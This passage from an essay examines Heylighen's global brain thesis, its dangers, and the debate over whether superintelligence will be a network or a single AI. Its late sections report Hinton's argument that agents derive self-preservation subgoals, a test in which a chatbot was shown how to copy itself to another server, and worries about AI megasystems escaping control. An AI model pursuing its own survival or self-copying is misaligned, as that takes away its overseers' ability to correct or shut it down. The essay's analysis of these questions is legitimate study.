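The history of the declaration only partly supports him. When the United Nations adopted it in 1948, no country voted against it, but eight abstained, including the Soviet Union, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, which was then introducing apartheid. A list of values also does not settle which should give way when two of them conflict. People who value both safety and human life can still disagree about the death penalty. The link with happiness does not resolve such conflicts either, because it shows that safety and freedom both matter but not how much of one to give up for the other.

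Faster discussion has not brought agreement so far. *Worldwide divergence of values* (Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev, 2024) compared surveys from 76 countries between 1981 and 2022 and found that values had moved further apart. The gap widened most over tolerance and self-expression, especially between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. The internet spread during these decades, so more communication evidently does not guarantee consensus, though values might have diverged even more without the internet.

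Even people who agreed fully on values would have conflicts of interest. Heylighen illustrates the benefit of common rules with the traffic code. Everyone is safer if all drivers keep to the same side of the road, and it matters little which side that is. In many conflicts, however, the choice of rule does matter. Suppose two countries share a river that carries 100 units of water a year, and each needs 60 for its farms. They may agree completely about the value of food and family, but they are still 20 units short, and any rule for dividing the water will favour one of them. Abundance would help, and cheap desalination might supply the missing 20 units. But abundance could not settle a contest for the same holy city or presidency, because more production does not create a second one.

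In the abstract for *The Global Brain*, a 2015 talk in Vienna, Heylighen proposes a mechanism for reducing conflict. People and devices strengthen useful connections and drop unproductive ones, which he expects to bring ever more cooperation. In the computer model that his institute was building, agents pass one another "challenges" (problems, opportunities or questions), and a link becomes stronger whenever they gain from what travels along it. But two linked people or groups may gain by harming someone else. For example, the rule would strengthen the link between two companies that secretly agree to raise their prices, because both benefit, even though their customers pay more.

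Heylighen knew that a network which only matched offers with demands would not account for harm to third parties. In the 2002 essay, he proposed that the transport system include this harm in its calculations. It could forbid noisy buses near a hospital, or make the train cheaper than the bus because it pollutes less. Sensors would measure air pollution, and the price of polluting journeys would rise automatically as pollution increased.

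This is a sensible way to run a transport system, but someone has to decide how much noise counts against travel time, which no sensor can measure. Suppose a bus can save 40 passengers 5 minutes each, 200 minutes in total, by driving past 30 quiet homes. If the system treats the noise in each home as equal to 5 lost minutes, the harm is 150 minutes and the bus takes the short cut. If it uses 10 minutes, the harm is 300 and the bus goes round. Heylighen leaves such corrections to the government, so the system's benevolence depends on the government's.

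In the example, the bus's short cut increases total happiness but leaves 30 households worse off, so the greatest happiness for the greatest number is not everyone's happiness. People also often demand things that make them unhappy, as smokers trying to quit do, so a network could satisfy every demand it received and still fall well short of benevolence.

### Four dangers on the way

In 2007 Heylighen thought that probably only a major catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or an asteroid impact, could stop the superorganism from developing. He is more cautious in "Return to Eden", where he lists four main dangers, all side effects of technological innovation. He adds that nobody can predict their precise impact because the system is non-linear, meaning a small cause can have a very large effect.

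The first danger is a cascading failure, in which one breakdown sets off another. Heylighen blames it on "hyperconnectivity", the result of low friction between the parts of society. The faulty CrowdStrike update of 19 July 2024 illustrates this danger. The company withdrew it after 78 minutes, and it crashed less than 1 per cent of Windows machines, but airlines, banks and hospitals depended on many of them. The same bad file reached all the computers directly, so the crashes themselves were not a cascade, but one followed at Delta Air Lines. Its software for assigning crews to flights could not keep up with the changes, so aircraft stood idle even after their computers were working again. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its losses at about $500 million.

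Heylighen's second danger is the spread of "psychological parasites" that make people lose touch with reality. Just as a tapeworm lives off its host without doing it any good, an idea or habit can spread because it holds people's attention, whether or not it benefits them. A frightening false rumour may travel further than a dull correction. This is a serious problem for Heylighen's own learning web, which strengthens the links that people use most, because such parasites are by definition good at attracting use. His later model rewards benefit instead of use, which would solve the problem if the network could tell the two apart. But clicks and viewing time are easy to count, while it may take years to find out whether something was good for a person.

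The third danger is that people will lose abilities through an unnatural, passive way of life. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025), Budzyń and colleagues documented a possible case at four Polish clinics. The clinics had introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen while a doctor examines a patient's bowel. The researchers compared examinations done without the system in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before the introduction and 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards.

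The doctors were experienced, and a fall of about a fifth within months is striking. But the researchers did not assign patients at random, so the two groups may have differed in ways that affected the result. The doctors were also working hard, not living the passive life Heylighen had in mind. If their skill did decline, then people can lose abilities just by leaving one part of a demanding job to a machine. The loss does most harm when the machine fails, so it makes a cascading failure more dangerous. During an outage like the one in July 2024, a hospital needs doctors who can manage without the software.

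The last of the four dangers is a conservative backlash against changes that come too fast. Heylighen counts it among the disturbances on the road to utopia, but in his own control theory a backlash can also be useful feedback. If people object because they have lost their work or privacy to a technology, their protest is evidence that society has moved away from a state they wanted. A system that aims at their happiness should respond to it. But some protests rest on false beliefs, and a society that gave in to every protest would lose real benefits, so the difficulty is telling which objections are sound.

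The four dangers do not include the deliberate abuse of power, which Heylighen covered later in his 2021 lecture notes. CLEA's *Technology & Society* gives the table of contents for these notes, in which a section on the return to Eden precedes a chapter with twelve headings on dangers and side effects. The headings still include psychological parasites and overly rapid change, but they add the use of technology for immoral purposes, its monopolisation by special interests and its effect on inequality. These additions matter for the promise of benevolence, because someone who controls part of the network may not want it to serve everyone.

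### Who would run the global immune system?

Heylighen proposes precautions against these dangers, including a "global immune system" that would deal with the greatest risks before they do harm. The idea extends the 2007 paper's account of police, courts and armies as society's immune system. In that paper, Heylighen describes an immune system as programmed to expel all "trespassers" who do not obey the rules of the game. Some trespassers come from inside, as cancer cells do in a body, and his examples from society are criminals, terrorists and computer viruses. He would leave hermits, monasteries and communes alone, even if they contributed nothing and ignored society's rules, as long as they did not endanger anyone else. He adds that criminals and people with mental disturbances may not meet this condition.

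The proposal is reasonable for computer viruses and epidemics, since almost everyone agrees that they are harmful. It is much harder to apply to the other dangers on his list. Fighting psychological parasites requires somebody to decide which ideas make people lose touch with reality, and preventing a conservative backlash requires deciding when opposition to a new technology becomes a threat. An immune system that learned how society normally behaves and reacted to every departure would be especially risky here, because it would also have reacted to the campaign to abolish slavery.

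A body has a fairly stable standard for such decisions. As its immune cells mature, it destroys most of those that would attack its own tissue, though some people still develop autoimmune diseases. Society has no equally settled standard because its members keep arguing about what the rules should be, and they need to be free to argue for the rules to improve.

Heylighen's 2007 defence of a limited role for central government offers a reason to give such decisions to a visible authority. He argued that people can examine a separate control system and replace it if it works badly. He pointed out that voters can remove a government but cannot replace the global market. The same reasoning favours an immune system with published rules, independent courts and officials whom the public can dismiss. In 2002 he described the global brain as having no person, organisation or computer in control. If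 such a network wrongly treated someone as a threat, that person would have no judge to appeal to or government to vote out.

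## Will superintelligence be a network or a single AI?

Heylighen's Eden depends on his prediction that superhuman intelligence will arise across the whole network of people and machines. If one AI became superintelligent first, that AI or its owner would have the powers he promises to everyone.

Heylighen had defended this prediction in *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), one of 26 commentaries on an article about the Singularity by the philosopher David Chalmers. The title alludes to a thought experiment about a brain living in a tank without a body. Heylighen thought that an AI closed off from the world would be in the same position and could not develop intelligence.

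### The case for an intelligence explosion

In *The Singularity* (2012), his reply to the commentaries, Chalmers restates his argument in three steps. People will build human-level AI within centuries. Within decades of that, AI will surpass the human level. Within further decades, AI will be as far beyond the smartest people as people are beyond a mouse. Each step assumes that nothing prevents it, such as a catastrophe, a shortage of resources or a decision to stop.

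Chalmers's main argument for human-level AI is that a computer could eventually emulate a brain. Going slightly beyond human level then requires only a method that people can extend a little. For the last and largest step, to superintelligence, he relies on his proportionality thesis, which says that if one system is more intelligent than another by some amount, the systems it can design will be more intelligent by that amount too. Each system can then design a more intelligent successor.

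### Why Heylighen thinks an AI needs a body

Heylighen instead sees all intelligence as continuous adaptation, which needs a rich flow of information in both directions between a body and its surroundings. A hiker crossing a stream on loose stones, for example, shifts her weight when she feels a stone wobble, rather than calculating the whole crossing in advance. This adaptation is the control loop of his superorganism model, applied to a single mind.

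A closed AI has no senses to detect its errors or effectors to correct them. It also has no values. Animals prefer food to poison because evolution eliminated those with the opposite preference, but a program has not undergone such selection. Without values, it cannot tell which problems are worth solving or which changes to its own design are improvements.

In a 2011 interview on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Heylighen argued to Ben Goertzel that an AI gets its knowledge from people, who learned it by dealing with the world. He suspected that even IBM's question-answering system Watson would be of little practical use without its huge database of human knowledge. He said an AI would solve the most problems if it could use every available sensor and effector on the planet, including people with smartphones as well as automatic devices. He concluded that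 superhuman intelligence can emerge only in a network of people, computers and other technologies.

That conclusion is stronger than the premises support. They show that an intelligence needs contact with the world, but not that people have to share in its thinking. A single AI could have a million cameras and pay people to run its errands. It would then have more ways to sense and act on the world than any animal, and still be one system with one set of goals.

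Heylighen told Goertzel that whether an AI runs on a few computers or across the whole internet is "merely a question of hardware implementation". Where an AI runs may not affect the quality of its answers, but it does affect who can inspect it, copy it or switch it off, and these are the main reasons to care whether a single AI will dominate.

### Square roots and squares

Heylighen's last argument concerns self-improvement. Chalmers expects each generation of AI to design a better one, but Heylighen points out that a process that feeds on its own results doesn't always grow explosively. His example is the square root. Taking it repeatedly, starting from 100, gives 10, 3.16, 1.78, 1.33 and so on, approaching 1.

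This is an odd picture of AI because the system would become less intelligent at each step. Starting below 1 illustrates the point better. For example, 0.01 leads to 0.1, 0.32, 0.56 and 0.75, which rise at every step but never get past 1.

Repeated squaring also applies a function to its own results. Starting from 2, it gives 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, but starting from 0.5, it gives 0.25 and 0.0625 and shrinks towards zero. The outcome depends on the function and sometimes on the starting point. Heylighen's example refutes the idea that self-improvement must explode, but it cannot show which function describes AI.

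A simple model, which is neither Heylighen's nor Chalmers's, makes the disagreement more precise. Suppose an AI scores 100 on some scale and designs a successor that scores 110. Each later gain is r times the previous one.

| r | Scores of the next generations | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 110, 115, 117.5 | 120 |
| 0.9 | 110, 119, 127.1 | 200 |
| 0.99 | 110, 119.9, 129.7 | 1,100 |
| 1 | 110, 120, 130 | none |
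| 2 | 110, 130, 170 | none |

Returns diminish whenever r is below 1, but progress may still level off far above the human level, even if it follows the S-curve that Heylighen expected in the interview. Such a curve rises steeply, then steadily, and finally flattens. He felt that progress might have stopped accelerating around 2000.

Chalmers deals with shrinking gains only in his answer to another commentator, the AI researcher Drew McDermott. He says his definitions require each generation to exceed the last by at least a fixed amount, δ, which in the model means that r is at least 1. This answers McDermott's formal objection but leaves open whether there will always be a next generation that much better. Chalmers has no conclusive argument that there will be, and he was disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries examined the proportionality thesis. But he thinks it would be very surprising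 if evolution had come close to the best possible mind. He adds that speed alone could put a being far beyond us, for example if it could repeat five years of the Manhattan Project in a second.

In the interview, Heylighen denied that any single scale can rank the intelligence of different kinds of system, which gave him a better objection than the square roots. A hedgehog may solve problems that defeat a magpie, and vice versa. Both Chalmers's δ and the series of square roots require a common scale. A defender of Chalmers could answer that the explosion needs growth in only one ability, designing AI. But an AI that excelled at designing its successors might still be poor at much else.

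### Chalmers's answer on bodies and values

Chalmers counts Heylighen as one of seven "wholehearted" skeptics, and one of the four who did not really engage with his premises. On bodies and culture, Chalmers answers that engineers can build them in. They could put the AI in a robot and surround it with other intelligent systems, or simulate a whole environment along with the brain, although that would take more computing power. He is intrigued by the idea that a lack of values might stop an intelligence explosion. But the only reason he finds in Heylighen to expect such a lack is that values require a rich environment, which Chalmers thinks an AI could have.

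This is a good answer to the claim that AI must stay in the vat, but an AI that learns from the world still has to wait to see the results of its actions. If it wants to know how a new fertiliser affects the soil over ten harvests, thinking a million times faster would not make the wheat grow any faster. A simulation would be quicker, but only if its makers already understood the soil well enough to simulate it. The need for a body could therefore slow an intelligence explosion without preventing it.

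### Which would come first?

In *Dialogue 11.1* (2015), published in the same book as "Return to Eden?", a critic praises a paper on the benevolent global brain for presenting it as a plausible way of organising the world, but sees no strong argument that it is particularly likely. The critic objects that individual AI systems might become superintelligent and dominant before it had time to flourish. The publication record links the dialogue to Heylighen but does not name the critic. Goertzel, who co-edited the book, had put a similar view to Heylighen in the 2011 interview.

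Goertzel expected someone, perhaps his own team, to create human-level AI on a fairly small network of computers within a few decades. This AI would join the global brain and make it much more intelligent. After using the global brain as an incubator, some AIs would leave the human world behind. He saw no clear reason why this would have to destroy humanity. Heylighen replied that the knowledge on the internet mattered more than any local AI, which could do little without it.

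His reply shows that an AI would need the network while it was learning, but not necessarily afterwards. Medical students depend on their teachers for years and then practise without them. The objection in the dialogue also applies to "Return to Eden?", where Heylighen argues that the global brain is possible and desirable. A single AI may also be possible, and whichever arrives first may rule out the other.

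### Goertzel's middle position

Goertzel also proposed a way to combine the two futures, borrowed from the global workspace theory of conscious attention. Most of the brain's specialised parts work at the same time without our noticing. When a problem is too hard for any one of them, the brain broadcasts it to all of them through a shared workspace, which has room for only one problem at a time. Goertzel wanted an advanced AI to serve as the workspace of the global brain, an idea he had presented at a workshop in Brussels in 2001.

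He developed it in an abstract in IEET's *General Artificial Intelligence and the Global Brain* (2013). The AI would study what people write and do on the internet and act as the network's "central conscious theater". The global brain would become more unified and pursue explicit goals, while the AI would become more intelligent by interacting with people and software. Eventually it could act as a "global AI nanny" and help society monitor its own behaviour.

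Heylighen saw no particular reason for the global brain to develop such a bottleneck, because billions of people and computers can work on many hard problems in parallel. He accepted that some news, such as an emerging pandemic, has to reach everyone at once. Goertzel suggested that problems far beyond any individual might still require a central workspace, and Heylighen agreed that this deserved more study.

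The proposal keeps people in the network but gives up much of what Heylighen valued in it, because whoever runs the workspace decides which problem gets the world's attention. Regulation would no longer come only from the parts acting on one another. Chalmers raises a practical difficulty with a stronger version of the nanny, which would prevent people from building other advanced AIs. A nanny is harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence, so a more intelligent ordinary AI would probably exist by the time the nanny was ready. Only a huge and well-coordinated project could avoid this, and one rogue competitor might defeat it.

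### Heylighen's claims and the AI of 2026

Mathematics has since provided a direct test of the claim that a mind needs a body. The 3-SAT problem is to find out whether some setting of a group of on-off switches meets every condition on a list. Each condition specifies positions for three switches and is met if at least one of them is in its specified position. A hundred switches have about 10³⁰ settings. For more than twenty years, many computer scientists assumed that any method's worst-case running time must grow exponentially with the number of switches. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) presents a method whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential. An internal Claude model found the core of the method with no human input. OpenAI's AI refuted the same assumption that month. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in *The Exponential Time Refutation*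 (October 2026), reports that OpenAI's proof came with a machine-checked version and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

The discovery required no body and no experiments on the outside world, because a computer can provide feedback by checking a mathematical proof line by line. At least in mathematics, Heylighen was wrong to think that superhuman results could come only from a network that includes people. His claim holds up better in fields that depend on experiments. For example, if nobody yet knows how a drug affects the liver, reasoning cannot replace a clinical trial.

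He was also right that AI would get its knowledge from people. Language models learn mostly from text written by people, who have bodies. But he underestimated what a machine could do with that knowledge. The method for 3-SAT was not in any textbook, and a physicist who learned from textbooks may likewise discover something that none of them contains.

Heylighen could reply that a model trained on the writing of millions of people is already part of the global brain, which includes people's information technology. But then almost any AI would be part of the global brain, including one that took over the world. His prediction could not be refuted, but it would also no longer rule out a superintelligence that is a single AI.

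The argument from values is less convincing today. Developers train language models to prefer some answers to others, and users give them tasks, so a system can acquire goals without evolving them. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026), the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton argues that it can also derive new goals from the ones it has. An agent that can set itself subgoals will realise that it must survive to finish its task, even if nobody told it to survive. The test that prompted his remarks is weak evidence, because the testers told a chatbot to pursue one aim regardless of the consequences and explained how it might copy itself to another server. Hinton's reasoning is sound even without the test, at least for an agent that can plan. A delivery robot, for example, has to keep its battery charged to make its deliveries.

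Heylighen still doubts that chatbots have goals of their own. In March 2026 he published "Why LLMs are Not Sentient" in his online newsletter, *The Self-Organizing Universe*, with a subtitle that connects the question to existential risk. Two days later he published a post about LLMs' lack of goal-directedness. Sentience matters greatly for a system's welfare, but much less for the danger it poses. By his own control theory, an AI agent that rewrites a program until it passes every test does have a goal. The control loop works just as well when a user supplies the preferred state as when evolution does.

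The dispute over diminishing returns remains open. AI systems now do part of the work of building their successors, so the feedback that Chalmers described has begun. But people also keep adding chips, data and money, which makes it hard to tell how much of each generation's improvement comes from the previous generation. A short period of fast or slow progress therefore does not establish whether r is above or below 1.

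### Many agents with one owner

Some recent work looks more like Heylighen's network. In December 2026 Google DeepMind announced a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions from the 1980s about the statistics of class groups in number theory, according to Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture*. A team of AI agents did the work with an internal version of the company's Gemini 4 model, the mathematician Carlo Pagano guided them, and a computer checked the main theorems.

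The work involved many agents and a person, so it does not match the picture of a single, isolated AI. It was not a global brain either, because one company owned the agents and could switch them all off, whereas nobody is in charge of all the buyers and sellers in the markets Heylighen describes.

Agents that run on the same model also lack the diversity that makes a crowd useful. If ten independent reviewers each have a one in ten chance of missing an error, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. If the reviewers are copies with the same blind spot, they all miss the error whenever one does, so the chance is still one in ten. Giving the copies different instructions may help, but it doesn't reliably remove a fault they share.

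In the IEET interview, long before such agents existed, Heylighen called commercial secrecy another major barrier to a true global brain. When Google and Amazon hide how they rank things, outsiders cannot easily detect self-serving manipulation or improve the methods. He cited Wikipedia as the example to follow. By that standard, a private company's team of agents falls well short of a global brain, however much information it has.

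Agents from different companies that interact over the internet come closer to what Heylighen imagined. Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that general intelligence may first appear in a group of agents with complementary skills, though no single agent has it. They propose letting such agents trade in controlled markets that record their actions and give them reputations to protect. The philosopher Susan Schneider, who lectured on the subject in Lisbon in 2024, argues that many people are already becoming nodes in a global brain network. She worries that AI services from separate companies could organise themselves into opaque "megasystems" that escape the usual methods of controlling an AI. Heylighen trusts the network because it organises itself, but Schneider sees self-organisation as the source of the danger, since making each service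 safe would not make the whole system safe.

People may also become a smaller part of such a network. In a book discussed in Undark's *Book Review* (2026), the writer Robert Wright foresees something like a global brain whose neurons are increasingly AIs. In March 2026, Heylighen urged readers to help information grow and not merely consume it, which would keep people active in the network. His argument that a global brain would be benevolent depends on people taking part, because it relies on connections growing stronger when those at both ends benefit. If most members of the network are AIs, a connection can grow stronger without benefiting any person.
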